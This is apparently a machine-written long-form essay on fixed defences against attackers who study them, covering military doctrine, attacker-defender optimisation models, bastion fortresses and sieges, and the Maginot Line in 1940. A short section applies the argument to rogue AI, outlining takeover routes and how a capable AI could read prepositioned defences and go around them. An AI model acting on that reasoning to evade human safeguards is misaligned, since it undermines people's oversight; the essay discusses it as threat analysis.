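# Fixed Defences against Attackers Who Study Them, from the Maginot Line to Rogue AI

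## What fixed defences are for and how attackers get past them

A fixed defence is a protective measure that its owner puts in place before an attack and that does not move or change during the attack. Examples include city walls, concrete forts, minefields, buried missile silos and the firewalls around company networks. Their main strength is preparation, because the builders choose the ground and can spend years on work that nobody could do under fire. But a defence that stands still for years also gives an opponent years to study it. An adaptive attacker is one who observes the defence and then chooses a route, time and method to suit it.

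The US Army's tactics manual, *FM 3-90* (2023), treats defence as usually the stronger form of fighting but normally unable to decide a battle alone. On this view, a defender holds ground to create the conditions for another action, usually a counterattack. Few fixed defences of any kind win anything by themselves, and their worth depends on what the owner does with the advantages they bring.

### What the owner gains

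Delay is the simplest advantage of a fixed defence. Attackers need time to breach an obstacle or find a way round it, and meanwhile the defender can shoot, bring up reinforcements, call out reservists or repair damage. How much the delay helps depends on how the defender uses it, so a gate that holds for an hour is valuable if help is forty minutes away but nearly worthless if help is a day away.

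Fixed defences also make an attack harder and more dangerous. Crossing a minefield takes engineers and special vehicles, and it exposes both to fire. If the difficulty and danger are great enough, the attacker may never attack, which is why the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Barriers, Obstacles, and Mine Warfare for Joint Operations* (2016) includes barriers among the means of deterrence before a war. A state that builds a barrier along a hostile border shows resolve without threatening to invade.

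Economy of force means holding one place with fewer or weaker troops so that the best can fight elsewhere. If a stretch of frontier needs ten divisions without forts and three with them, the forts free seven divisions, even if no enemy ever comes near. This benefit is easy to overlook because it appears away from the wall. The Joint Chiefs' 2011 edition lists freeing combat forces for offensive use as a reason to build barriers. But the troops left behind the wall are fewer or weaker, and they have to cope if it fails.

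Channelling means using obstacles to push attackers towards a place the defenders have chosen. US Army engineers call this a "turn", and their manual *Combined Arms Obstacle Integration* (2003) describes how to build one. The line of obstacles starts at ground that vehicles cannot cross, such as a cliff or a swamp, so attackers cannot go round that end. The obstacles nearest this anchor point are easy to see and look hard to cross. Those further along look simpler, and the defenders leave a way past in the direction they want the attackers to take. When the attackers arrive, the defenders concentrate their fire on the anchor point, then shift it along the attackers' exposed flank as they turn away. If the attackers break through at the anchor point, the whole operation may fail, according to the chapter *Obstacle-Integration Principles*.

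A turning obstacle works only if the attacker avoids it. An enemy's detour around a defence is therefore poor evidence by itself that the defence failed, because the result also depends on what was waiting at the other end. Military engineers call an obstacle meant to stop an attacker outright a "block". It takes more resources than any other kind of tactical obstacle, and they reserve it for critical points.

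### Why an obstacle needs watching, fire and a reserve

The engineers' manual opens with two stories. In February 1943 (the manual misprints the year as 1942), an American engineer lieutenant set out with a truckload of mines to protect an infantry battalion near the Kasserine Pass in Tunisia. Nobody at the company's command post could tell him where to put them. At half past three in the morning he received twelve of the forty men he had been promised, with no tools for burying mines, and he had to choose a site he had never seen in daylight. The men scattered the mines across about 100 metres of ground, most in plain view, and no American weapon covered them. German engineers quickly cleared the road, and their column drove on.

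In August 1950 an American regiment on the Taegu–Sangju road in Korea defended a minefield properly. It laid anti-tank mines close enough to its own positions to cover them with small arms, and worked out the artillery and mortar ranges to the minefield beforehand. The North Korean tanks would halt at the mines and send infantry forward to clear a path. The Americans then fired on the infantry and the waiting tanks together. In one night they destroyed eighteen tanks and four self-propelled guns and took light casualties.

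These are teaching stories, and the Tunisian minefield had other problems besides a lack of covering fire. But mines hold up a tank only until someone clears them. That work is merely tedious if nobody is guarding the minefield, but machine-gun fire may make it impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff publication therefore requires forces to observe their obstacles, cover them with fire and protect them against bypassing, breaching and clearing. Most barriers need a guard because they work by slowing people down. An exception is the concrete of a missile silo, which resists a blast with nobody watching it.

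The guard also needs outside help, because an obstacle cannot follow an attacker who goes elsewhere. A mobile reserve is a force held back so that it can move to wherever the attack falls. *FM 3-90* lists several jobs for it, including blocking a route the enemy has opened, reinforcing troops in trouble and counterattacking. A "mobile defence" is built almost entirely around this idea. A smaller fixing force holds or steers the attackers while a striking force, with most of the defender's strength, waits to hit them once they have advanced too far. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz had the same combination in mind in *On War* (1832), when he called the defensive form of war "a shield made up of well-directed blows".

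In *On War*, Clausewitz also described what happened when defenders relied on fortifications without striking back. Eighteenth-century armies had tried to close whole frontiers with cordons, long lines of posts and earthworks, but attackers often broke through. Defenders spread evenly over a hundred kilometres are weak everywhere, and attackers need to be strong at only one point. Clausewitz says that for a time it became fashionable to speak of all entrenchments with contempt.

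The other common remedy is defence in depth, which puts several layers in sequence so that passing one does not decide the outcome. People usually justify it by multiplying the chances of getting past each layer. If each of three layers stops nine intruders in ten, and the layers fail independently, only one intruder in a thousand gets through all three. But if a single trick or stolen key opens every layer, the figure goes back to one in ten. Accidents and clumsy attackers seldom expose a flaw that several layers share, but an adaptive attacker will look for it.

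### Five ways past

1. *Going around.* The attackers leave the defence standing and take a route it does not cover, as the German army did in 1940 when its main thrust passed beyond the strongest works of the Maginot Line, France's chain of border forts. Every defence ends somewhere, and the joints inside it can serve as ends too. *FM 3-90* warns commanders that an enemy who can identify the boundary between two defending units will often attack along it.

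2. *Using a technique the designers did not foresee.* Builders prepare for the methods they know about. A fort whose guns cover every approach on the ground may have nothing that can hit soldiers who land on its roof.

3. *Improving a known weapon.* In this case the owner knows exactly what is coming and misjudges only the pace. A shelter that survives a warhead landing a kilometre away may not survive one that lands much closer, so better aim can make it obsolete without any change in the shelter or the explosive.

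4. *Saturating the defence.* Wherever defenders must deal with attackers one by one, there is a maximum rate. Guns that can engage ten aircraft an hour can take on a raid of ten, but if a hundred aircraft cross in that hour, ninety of them fly past untouched. Every gun may have worked perfectly.

5. *Working from inside.* A barrier does little about somebody who is already across it, whether a bribed guard or an intruder who has logged in with a stolen password. The checks at the gate may even help such a person, since the people inside assume that anyone they meet has passed them.

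Attackers freely combine these methods, but each leaves the owner with different benefits. Attackers who go around usually lose time on the detour, and the defences have still let the owner hold that line with fewer troops. Attackers who get through with a new technique avoid the delay, and they meet the weaker troops the owner posted there because the place seemed safe.

### The defender commits first

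All five methods rely on the defender moving first. The owner of a fixed defence chooses where to put it and builds it, and cannot easily change it afterwards. The attacker can look at the result before choosing how to attack. *FM 3-90* describes this as the attacker's inherent advantage of initiative, which covers the time, place, direction and strength of the attack.

Operations researchers have turned the same idea into a planning method. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) presents models in which a defender protects some assets, and an attacker sees the defences and then does as much damage as limited resources allow. One example is a city with more subway stations than guard teams. In a simple version with invented numbers, three stations are worth 10, 8 and 5 to an attacker who can strike only one, and a guard team makes a station useless as a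 target. With no guard, the city loses 10. If it posts its only team at the most valuable station, the attacker sees the team and strikes the second station instead. The city then loses 8, so the team has saved 2 by guarding a station worth 10.

The value of a defence against an attacker who can see it depends on how good the next-best target is. The defence is nearly worthless if that target is almost as good as the first, but it can still be worth a lot when the attacker moves elsewhere. Brown and colleagues tested this on a standard model of an electricity grid with 69 power lines, in which the attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour in unmet demand. With the best protection, the attacker switched to four entirely different lines, and the cost fell by more than half, to $421,028 an hour.

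The optimal plan protected only two of the four lines in the worst attack, and the attacker still did not return for the other two. Protecting all four and then spending what remained as well as possible left a cost of $538,192 an hour, almost 28 percent above the optimum. The best choice depends on the whole set of attacks still possible once the defence is in place, which a list of assets ranked by importance does not show. The best set of nine things to protect may not include everything in the best set of eight, which is awkward for anyone who builds fixed defences one at a time and cannot move the earlier ones.

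All this assumes an attacker who knows everything. Brown and colleagues consider that assumption prudent, even though real attackers are often ignorant or clumsy and planning for a perfect one might waste money. They reason that a less capable attacker can do no worse damage than the model predicts. They also found that public sources often supplied all the information needed to plan a devastating attack on an infrastructure system. But the assumption leaves out whatever the defender might gain by hiding things. In their model of the border near Yuma, Arizona, an infiltrator faced a 4 percent chance of detection with no added security. Visible checkpoints, patrols, sensors and a helicopter raised that to only 7 to 11 percent, because the infiltrator could plan around them. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks, on the route the infiltrator would otherwise have taken, raised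 it to 60 percent. The modellers admit that the absolute figures are rough, and infiltrators would eventually catch on, but the size of the gap is still a fair measure of how much an attacker can gain by studying the defences first.

Brown and colleagues conclude from such results that the attacker has the advantage, whereas classical military theory gives it to the defender. The two views conflict less than they seem to. The classical claim concerns the fight at a prepared position, where the defender knows the ground and has had time to dig in. The modellers have in mind a large and scattered set of targets, where the attacker can avoid a strong position and attack a weaker one. Which view fits a given defence depends largely on whether the attacker has a weaker target available. Moving first can even help the defender, if the visible protection is good enough to leave no target worth attacking.

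### The question about AI

The same reasoning now comes up in discussions of rogue AI, meaning an AI system outside human control that pursues goals harmful to people. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) consider two ways such a system might take over: working its way gradually into society's systems before a coordinated strike, or launching a rapid "blitz" against existing weaknesses. They doubt that friendly AI could reliably stop it, partly because only the defender has to obey the law, and they put most hope in many layers of protection. Prepositioned defences, which are fixed defences installed early, appeal to people who share this doubt because nobody has to make a quick decision when the attack comes. But the defender has to commit first, often in public, against an opponent that may be very good at reading and planning. A capable AI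 might use what it knows about the defences to avoid them. How much protection would then remain depends on whether the defences leave it a good way round, and on whether some of them would hold even against an attacker that knew exactly where they were.

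## Bastion fortresses and the timetable of a siege

Bastion fortresses protected many of Europe's towns from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth. Attackers knew how they worked, because engineers on both sides read the same manuals, and a well-supplied army could usually take one. Rulers still paid for them because each one delayed an attacker by weeks or months, and engineers could estimate the delay in advance.

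### Why tall walls fell

The main strength of a medieval castle wall was its height. Ladders couldn't overcome it, and siege engines seldom brought the wall down, so besiegers usually waited for the food inside to run out. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War* (Clifford Rogers, 1993) gives the lengths of sieges from the wars between England and France. Rouen held out for nearly six months in 1418–19, Cherbourg for seven months and Melun for eighteen weeks. The English had many large guns at Rouen, but hunger ended the siege.

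Cannon improved quickly between about 1400 and 1430. Gunmakers lengthened the barrels of large guns from at most one and a half times the width of the ball to three times or more. The burning powder pushed the ball for longer, so it left the gun faster and hit much harder. Crews also no longer had to seal each ball in place with wet mud and straw and wait for the seal to dry before firing. Harfleur in Normandy resisted an English siege for more than three months in 1440, but surrendered to the French in 1449 after a seventeen-day bombardment. The English had brought relatively few guns in 1440, so the difference owes more to artillery than to any change in the walls. Geoffrey Parker noted in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660* (1976) that by the 1480s Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain could bring almost 180 siege guns against the strongholds of Granada, which had held out for centuries.

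A high wall was now a weakness. Gunners could easily hit it from a distance, and once they had broken the base, the rest collapsed under its own weight.

### The geometry of a bastion

Italian engineers began experimenting with new designs around 1450 and had a mature design by the 1520s. They made the wall low and very thick, sank it into a ditch and backed it with earth to absorb the shot. Historians call this design the *trace italienne*, or Italian outline. Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, admits that he introduced the phrase in 1972 and cannot find anyone in the period who used it. He now wants historians to drop it.

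Low walls are easier to climb, so defenders had to stop infantry before they reached them. Older round and square towers made that difficult because defenders on the neighbouring walls could not see or hit the ground directly in front of each tower. Attackers who reached this "dead ground" could work at the base of the tower in relative safety.

A bastion is a low platform shaped like an arrowhead that juts out from a corner of the wall. Its two long outer sides, the faces, meet at a point, and two short sides, the flanks, join it to the main wall. Each bastion depends on its neighbours for protection, since the guns in a flank fire along the wall and across the face of the next bastion. Engineers angled each face to follow that line of fire, so that attackers could not shelter in front of it.

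Attackers first reached the glacis, a long bare slope rising gently towards the fortress. Defending infantry stood behind its crest on a sheltered walkway called the covered way. Beyond that was a wide ditch, with the main wall on the far side. The glacis gave attackers no cover and hid the lower part of the wall from their guns, so they normally had to bring heavy cannon up to the edge of the covered way to make a good breach.

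Outworks in or beyond the ditch delayed besiegers further. The most important was the ravelin, a triangular work in front of the wall between two bastions. At Landau, a French fortress in the Rhine valley, a larger outwork occupied high ground to the north-west so that besiegers could not put cannon there. *Attack and Defense at the 1704 Siege of Landau* (Clare, 2010) describes how the garrison could also flood the surroundings through locks on the river. The south side was the driest, so the designer expected an attack there and strengthened that side most.

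### Vauban's method

That designer was Sébastien Le Prestre de Vauban (1633–1707), Louis XIV's leading military engineer, who was even better known for capturing fortresses than for building them. He directed at least forty-eight sieges, according to Gavin Daly (2022), in *Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century*, and his manual, first published in 1737, became the most influential of the century. The heritage network Sites Vauban counts twelve stages in his siege method.

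The besieging army first surrounded the town, a step called investment. It dug one line of earthworks facing the garrison and another facing outwards, against any army that came to help. Then it opened a long trench parallel to the walls, up to about 600 yards away, near the limit of effective cannon fire. From this "first parallel" the diggers pushed a narrow approach trench towards the fortress in zigzags, because a gun on the walls could have fired down the whole length of a straight one. They dug a second parallel closer in, moved guns up to it, and often dug a third. The besiegers' infantry could gather in the parallels to drive off sorties, the garrison's raids on the trenches. Vauban probably first used the system at Maastricht in 1673.

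Vauban gave his artillery separate tasks, according to EBSCO's biographical entry on him. Mortars and "ricochet" batteries kept down the defenders' fire. A ricochet gun used a reduced charge, so that the ball skipped along the top of the rampart and hit the men and guns behind the parapet. The heaviest guns made the breach, firing at short range until enough wall had collapsed for an assault party to get through.

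A usable breach normally ended the siege. By the customs Daly describes, a governor who had resisted until then could surrender with honour, and his garrison might march out with its weapons. If he fought on and the besiegers had to storm the breach, they were entitled to kill the garrison and sack the town. But a governor who surrendered too early faced disgrace, and sometimes execution by his own ruler. Both sides had a reason to stop at about the same point, so the progress of the trenches became a fair guide to the date of surrender.

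### Forty-eight days

Vauban's model timetable allowed the besieger 48 days, according to the military historian James Falkner on HistoryNet. Real sieges varied widely around that figure. Clare gives the lengths of the sieges of Landau and Lille, and cites a longer table in Jamel Ostwald's *Vauban under siege*.

| Siege | Length in days |
|---|---|
| Maastricht, 1673 | 17 |
| Ath, 1697 | 20 |
| Landau, 1703 | 35 |
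| *Vauban's model* | *48* |
| Landau, 1704 | 77 |
| Landau, 1702 | 84 |
| Lille, 1708 | 117 |

Vauban directed the two shortest sieges. At Ath, in what is now Belgium, he was attacking a fortress of his own design, so no besieger could have known the defences better. He also had 40,000 soldiers and 20,000 civilian labourers against a garrison of 3,850. Even with these advantages, the French needed twenty days to take the fortress. They used 27,050 cannonballs and lost only about 200 men killed and wounded.

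The siege of Landau in 1704 lasted nearly four times as long. Its governor, Yrieix de Laubanie, raided the besiegers' trenches and dug mines against them. Clare also blames autumn rain, flooded ground and a slow besieging commander who started without all his heavy guns. The walls set a rough minimum length for the siege, and the people on both sides determined how much longer it lasted.

Attackers could save some of this time by accepting heavier casualties. A commander could send thousands of men across the open glacis to rush the covered way instead of digging up to it. Ostwald calls this approach "vigor" and contrasts it with Vauban's ideal of efficiency. Vauban's admirers thought the lives saved by digging were worth a few extra days.

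Attackers seldom wanted to bypass a fortress. A strong garrison left behind them could raid their supplies, and in flat regions such as the Low Countries, whoever held the main towns controlled the countryside.

### Buying time for an army

Defenders planned around the same estimates. *Traitté de la deffense des places*, a French treatise on defending fortresses, estimates how long a siege will last and then works out the garrison, ammunition and food needed. A king could use the estimate to judge whether a relieving army would arrive in time. If the army needed 60 days to reach a fortress that could hold for 48, it would arrive too late, but the siege would still have taken up nearly seven weeks of the enemy's campaigning season.

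In August 1704 the Duke of Marlborough and his Austrian allies destroyed much of a French army at Blenheim in Bavaria. The fortress of Landau then delayed their advance, as its garrison of about 7,000 held out until 25 November against more than ten times as many allied troops. Clare argues that the siege protected the French retreat and kept Marlborough from exploiting his victory, although he still achieved his objectives for the year.

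Four years later Marlborough beat the French again and reached the double line of fortresses that Vauban had built along France's northern border. Lille fell in December 1708, after most of the campaigning season had gone. Tournai and Mons followed in 1709, four more fortresses in 1710 and Bouchain in 1711. The allies won every siege, but slowly and with heavy casualties. Queen Anne dismissed Marlborough at the end of 1711, the French had some successes in 1712, and Louis XIV made peace on fairly good terms in 1713.

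Falkner credits the fortresses with saving France from ruin. Politics in London mattered too, and France still had a field army, however weak. But even though the allies captured the fortresses one after another, they gave French generals time to recover and British politicians time to tire of the war.

### Did fortresses create large armies?

Bastions are also central to a long dispute about why European armies and states grew. The historian Michael Roberts proposed in a 1955 lecture that a "military revolution" took place between 1560 and 1660. He thought it began with tactics, when Dutch and Swedish commanders replaced large squares of pikemen with thinner lines of drilled musketeers. Rulers could not afford to train such men and then dismiss them after each campaign, so they kept standing armies. Better soldiers made more ambitious strategies possible, those strategies required more troops,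 and larger armies put a heavier burden on society.

In 1976 Parker agreed that armies had grown but rejected this explanation because the growth had started too early. Emperor Charles V had 55,000 men at the siege of Metz in 1552, and Spain's Army of Flanders numbered 86,000 in 1574, when Maurice of Nassau, the Dutch commander in Roberts's account, was six years old.

Parker pointed to fortresses instead. Traditional bombardment and assault no longer worked against a bastioned town, so attackers had to surround it and starve it out, which took enormous numbers of men. As evidence, he noted that war in fortified country became a series of sieges, while battles remained frequent in places with few bastions, such as Germany and the British Isles. He estimated that the armed forces of the major states grew tenfold between 1530 and 1710. His figures for France rise from 50,000 men in the 1550s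 to 150,000 in the 1630s and 400,000 in the 1700s.

Even in 1976 Parker did not attribute these changes to walls alone. Armies stopped growing for about forty years in the middle of the sixteenth century because no government could yet organise, pay and feed more men. Further growth depended on better administration, greater wealth, roads and credit. Lenders came to trust the Dutch Republic so much that in an emergency it could raise a million florins in two days at 3 percent interest.

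John Lynn tested the theory on France in 1991. If armies grew because bastions were hard to besiege, the armies at sieges should have grown along with the total, but Lynn found that they had not. The sieges already mentioned fit his finding. Charles V brought more men to Metz in 1552 than the 40,000 or so whom Louis XIV's commanders used at Maastricht in 1673 and at Ath in 1697, when the French army as a whole was far larger. Three sieges are too few to prove much, and separate armies often stood guard while others dug. Still, Lynn's finding is a serious problem for the idea that longer siege lines forced armies to grow.

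Fortresses may have swelled armies in another way, since every fortified town needed a garrison. Mahinder Kingra (1993), in *The Trace Italienne and the military revolution during the Eighty Years War*, applied the debate to the Dutch struggle for independence from Spain, where modern fortifications were especially dense. According to *Was there a Military Revolution*, a set of University of Oregon lecture notes, the Netherlands had about 43 kilometres of modern defences by 1572, and by 1629 the Dutch Republic needed 128,877 soldiers just to defend its fortresses. That many soldiers is hard to accept as a normal garrison, because Parker puts the entire Dutch army of the 1630s at 50,000.

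Jeremy Black disputes the dates, placing the major changes in the Middle Ages and after 1660, with fairly limited change in between. The French figures partly support him, because by far the largest increase comes late. Newer estimates would make that increase even steeper. The history blog Weapons and Warfare reports that French field forces under Cardinal Richelieu, who governed until 1642, numbered only 70,000 to 80,000, plus garrisons. But Rogers thinks Black seriously underestimates what happened in the sixteenth century.

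Rogers objects to the idea of a single revolution. He describes several, each responding to an imbalance the previous one created. Infantry overcame mounted knights in the fourteenth century, cannon overcame castles in the fifteenth, and bastions restored the defender's advantage in the sixteenth. The changes Roberts described came later. Rogers borrows the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology for this pattern of long, quiet periods broken by short bursts of change.

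Parker has now adopted that model. His 2022 chronology dates cannon that could smash walls to the 1430s, fortresses that could withstand them to the 1520s, larger field armies to the 1540s and musket volleys to the 1590s. He draws on recent archaeology at Lützen in Germany, where Swedish and imperial armies fought in 1632 and archaeologists have recovered almost 3,000 bullets, mostly of standard musket size. The bullets strengthen the case that firearms were important in battle, but they cannot show how fortresses affected armies. Critics still reject Parker's larger claim that military innovation explains Europe's overseas conquests. In 2019 Scott Taylor declared the theory dead and accused Parker of misunderstanding non-European armies.

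The growth of armies by 1700 is the best-established part of the theory, and Roberts's explanation that drill and tactics caused it is among the weakest. Bastions probably contributed because they required garrisons, but only states that could raise the money could maintain such large armies. The effect of fortresses on the pace of war is easier to see. *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* treats time as a neglected element of the new warfare, in which campaigns slowed and wars became a series of long, often indecisive sieges.

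## The Maginot Line and the attack that went around it

The Maginot Line was a chain of forts, bunkers and obstacles that France built along its German and Italian borders, mostly between 1929 and 1939. It was named after André Maginot, the war minister who got parliament to pay for it. In May 1940 the main German force went around its northern end, and within six weeks France had signed an armistice. People have since used the name for expensive protection that gives false confidence, although French planners had expected the Germans to go around the line and had designed it partly to make them do so.

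### Why France built it

After the First World War, France had about 40 million people and Germany had 70 million. The war had cut the French birth rate, so only about half the usual number of young men would be due for call-up each year between 1936 and 1940, according to Ng's *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”*. Parliament reduced military service to one year in 1928. The wartime army would consist largely of reservists, who needed two to three weeks to reach their units and prepare. The generals feared a sudden attack during those weeks and wanted forts that could hold it off with few men.

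France also had to protect Lorraine, a region close to the border that it had recovered from Germany in 1918. It would need Lorraine's mines and heavy industry in a long war. French troops had been occupying the German Rhineland as a buffer, but the last of them left in June 1930.

France's leaders did not believe they could beat Germany alone. They needed Britain, which supplied a third of France's coal and whose ships carried about a third of the goods arriving in French ports. A purely defensive line showed the British that France would not start a war. A German attack through Belgium would also make British help more likely and keep the fighting out of France. The political scientist Ariel Ilan Roth concludes that the line's purpose was to make outflanking France far more attractive than attacking it head-on. The line would channel the Germans into Belgium, where the French planned to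 meet them with their best armies.

### How the layers worked

The line was 20 to 25 kilometres deep. At the border, small garrisons in fortified houses would raise the alarm, blow up bridges and block the roads. Troops in blockhouses behind them would delay the attackers while crews manned the main position, which began about ten kilometres back. There, six rows of upright steel rails blocked tanks, and barbed wire blocked infantry. Gunners covered both from concrete bunkers called casemates and from large underground forts called *ouvrages*.

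Colonel Tricaud, an army engineer, had proposed the design of these forts in 1927. He scattered the guns among separate concrete blocks on the surface, so that a bombardment could not easily hit them all. Tunnels joined the blocks to barracks, magazines and a power station 20 to 40 metres down. The Musée du Génie's *La ligne Maginot* describes how some gun turrets sank into the concrete when they were not firing, filters and raised air pressure kept out poison gas, and a fort could live on its own stores for three months. The largest fort, Hackenberg, had seventeen fighting blocks and a crew of about a thousand. *What Was The Maginot Line?*, by the Cardiff historian Kevin Passmore, puts its cost at more than 170 million francs before its guns were installed.

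Neighbouring forts protected one another much as bastions had. If German soldiers climbed onto one fort, the next could shell its roof without hurting the crew under the concrete. Infantry and field artillery, called "interval troops", held the open ground between the forts and could counterattack. A fort that lost both its neighbours' fire and its interval troops could defend itself only with its own guns.

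Not every sector reached this standard. Of the 142 *ouvrages*, 84 stood in the Alps and only 58 in the north-east. Along the Rhine the engineers built casemates but no artillery forts, because they counted on the river as a barrier. In the Saar gap, between the two strongest regions, they relied on flooding and light blockhouses.

### What it cost

The Musée du Génie puts the Maginot Line's cost at more than 5 billion francs, Ng at 5.3 billion, and History Today's *‘The Maginot Line’ by Kevin Passmore review* at about 6 billion. Another figure in circulation, 3 billion, is close to the 2.9 billion that parliament voted in January 1930, so it probably leaves out the later programmes. Cardiff University's *The Maginot Line*, the page for Passmore's research project, gives more than €7 billion in today's prices.

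Critics have long argued that France should have spent this money on tanks and aircraft, and the encyclopedia entry *Maginot Line* still does. But the rearmament programmes that followed were much larger. The government approved 14 billion francs in 1936 and 12 billion in 1938, and in 1939 it planned another 65 billion for the years to 1943. Several devaluations had shrunk the franc by then, so the real gap was smaller than these figures suggest. Even so, France had 3,254 tanks in 1940 against about 2,500 German ones. The criticism is stronger for the years before 1936, when fortification was the only military project with substantial long-term funding.

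### Why the strong works stopped short of Belgium

The strongest works ended near Longuyon, opposite Luxembourg. From 1934 the army extended them westwards with cheaper "new fronts", mostly simple blockhouses. Money was short, and the high water table in Flanders would have flooded deep tunnels, but the larger difficulty was diplomatic. General Brousseau, who commanded the Metz sector, told a visiting American officer in 1939 that a line on the Belgian-German border needed Belgian consent, and that one on the Franco-Belgian border would abandon an ally to the Germans.

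Belgium had been France's ally since 1920, and the French had planned to fight beside its army. In 1936 Germany sent troops back into the Rhineland and France did not stop them, so Belgium gave up the alliance, declared itself neutral, and refused to let French troops in before an invasion. The French still planned to fight in Belgium, but they would have to start from their own border after the Germans had attacked.

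The Ardennes, a region of wooded hills with the River Meuse behind it, lay between Belgium's central plain and the end of the strong fortifications. The French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, thought a major attack there unlikely. If one came, he expected the roads to slow it enough for him to bring up reserves. But in a map exercise that General Gaston Prételat ran in 1938, the Germans came through the Ardennes and reached the Meuse in about sixty hours. Gamelin thought Prételat had assumed the worst.

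### From the first German plan to Manstein's

General Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, drew up the first plan in October 1939. It called for a push through central Belgium towards the River Somme, much as the French expected. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, says that the first three drafts all put the main attack in Belgium. If the Germans had carried out any of them, they would have met the best Allied troops head-on.

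On 9 January 1940 a German major, Erich Hoenmanns, offered to fly another major, Helmuth Reinberger, to Cologne. The next morning Hoenmanns got lost in fog, apparently cut off the fuel by mistake, and crash-landed near Mechelen-aan-de-Maas in neutral Belgium. Reinberger was carrying orders for airborne troops in the coming invasion. He tried to burn them behind a bush and later pushed them into a stove at the guardhouse, but a Belgian captain pulled them out. The charred pages showed that Germany intended to attack both Belgium and the Netherlands, but gave no date.

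The Belgians let Reinberger believe that nothing useful had survived. He told the German attachés so, which reassured Berlin for a time. Gamelin hoped the scare would finally open Belgium to his troops and moved them up to the border, but the Belgians kept it closed.

Judging by the dates, this crash played a smaller part in changing the German plan than some accounts claim. Lieutenant-General Erich von Manstein, chief of staff of the army group facing the Ardennes, had proposed in October that the main attack be shifted there. Halder repeatedly rejected the idea, and in late January he had Manstein promoted to a command in eastern Germany. Two of Manstein's former staff officers then told Hitler about it. Hitler, who had never liked Halder's plan, ordered the change on 13 February and heard Manstein in person on the 17th, and the army issued the new plan on the 24th. The crash prompted another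 review of a plan that was already in trouble, but it probably did more to mislead the Allies, who had seen genuine evidence of an attack through Belgium and had little reason to expect one elsewhere.

Under the new plan, Army Group B would invade the Netherlands and northern Belgium and draw the Allies forward. According to TheCollector's *Why Did the Maginot Line Fail to Stop the 1940 Invasion*, Army Group A would cross the Ardennes with about 45 divisions, including seven of Germany's ten armoured (panzer) divisions. It would then cross the Meuse and cut behind the Allied armies. Army Group C, with 19 divisions and no panzers, would keep the French busy opposite the Maginot Line. Weapons and Warfare's *1st Lieutenant Germer’s Engineer Assault Team Attack* describes how the Germans sent elite units through Army Group C's sector on their way elsewhere, then used misleading signs to suggest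 that tanks had stayed behind.

The Germans also knew, from intercepted French signals, that an attack in the north would bring three French armies and most of the British force into Belgium. Gamelin's reaction was nearly as predictable as the forts, and far more useful to the Germans. In *Strange Victory* (2000), the American historian Ernest May describes war games in which Ulrich Liss, the head of German intelligence on the Western armies, played the Allied commander. Liss sent his forces into Belgium and reacted slowly when the attack came through the Ardennes.

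The German plan was still a gamble, and most German generals thought it too risky. Germany held no armour in reserve, and long columns of vehicles filled a few forest roads where Allied bombers could have attacked them.

### The crossing at Sedan

The invasion began on 10 May. Panzer units reached the Meuse on the afternoon of the 12th, close to Prételat's timetable. The next day German infantry and engineers crossed at Sedan and Monthermé in France and at Dinant in Belgium.

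Sedan did have fortifications, meant to delay an attacker until reinforcements arrived. Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector* counts 61 bunkers added there by 10 May, with others almost finished. But bunkers counted towards the official total once their concrete had been poured, and many lacked the steel shutters for their gun ports. A few had no door. A German officer who crossed near Donchery found some still inside their wooden moulds. The high command had given this part of the front to some of its weakest divisions, made up of older reservists, because the ground seemed easy to defend.

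Around Sedan the Germans had about 60,000 men against 20,000 French. They had fewer artillery pieces, 141 to 174, and by French reckoning should have waited for more, but they used nearly 1,500 aircraft instead. The local French counterattack did not begin until the morning of the 14th, when German tanks were already crossing the river. The panzer commanders then ignored orders to wait for their infantry and drove for the English Channel. They cut off the Allied armies in Belgium, and the Allies evacuated 338,000 men from Dunkirk.

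### What happened where the works came under attack

La Ferté was the last fort on the line's north-western extension and one of the weakest. It had machine guns and anti-tank guns but no artillery. The Germans attacked it from 15 May with heavy guns and assault engineers, and took it on the 19th. The ventilation failed during the fighting, and StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Passmore's history attributes the deaths of almost the entire crew to this and the assault. Passmore gives the crew as 106, while other accounts say all 107 men died.

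The attack on La Ferté, a small fort at the edge of the line, also diverted French tanks. Ng says heavy tanks from the 3rd Armoured Division went to relieve the fort when the German breakthrough was only about ten miles to the north. They were among the few tanks that might have struck the German bridgehead.

On 14 June, the day Paris fell, six German divisions attacked the line from the front in the Saar gap, between Saint-Avold and Puttelange, after an intense bombardment. The French high command had already ordered a general withdrawal to the south, although History Today credits the assault with forcing the retreat. The Germans broke through as the interval troops were leaving, then captured four small forts on either side of the gap. On 15 June other German divisions crossed the Rhine, where the French had casemates but no artillery forts, and then took Colmar and Strasbourg. Another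 attack broke through a weak stretch in the Vosges mountains.

The French did better near Wissembourg, in one of the strongest sectors, where they repulsed a German attack. Dive bombers hit the nearby fort of Schoenenbourg, but it kept working. The Germans had more success against some smaller works, and direct fire from an 88-millimetre gun wrecked an armoured observation dome at Oberroedern-Sud. They took none of the large artillery forts by force before the armistice, and the crews of those forts came out on government orders, some not until July. Musée du Génie claims that no fort of any kind was taken by force before the armistice, but the Germans took La Ferté and the four forts in the Saar that way.

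In the Alps the line faced Italy, which declared war on 10 June. The Ministère de la Défense's *Une bataille oubliée* puts General René Olry's force at 190,000 men against about 450,000 Italians. His engineers blew up bridges, roads and tunnels on the first night. The Italians launched a general offensive on 21 June. They made small gains in the Maurienne valley and occupied part of the coastal town of Menton, but the French held almost everywhere else. *La ligne Maginot des Alpes* (Dereymez, 2014) credits the fortifications with helping to stop the Italians. The mountains, the cold and poor Italian equipment also helped, and the offensive lasted only four days. By then German columns were coming down the Rhône valley behind Olry. The forts faced the wrong way to stop them, so he assembled a second front from reservists, sailors and stragglers, which held the Germans short of Grenoble and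 Chambéry.

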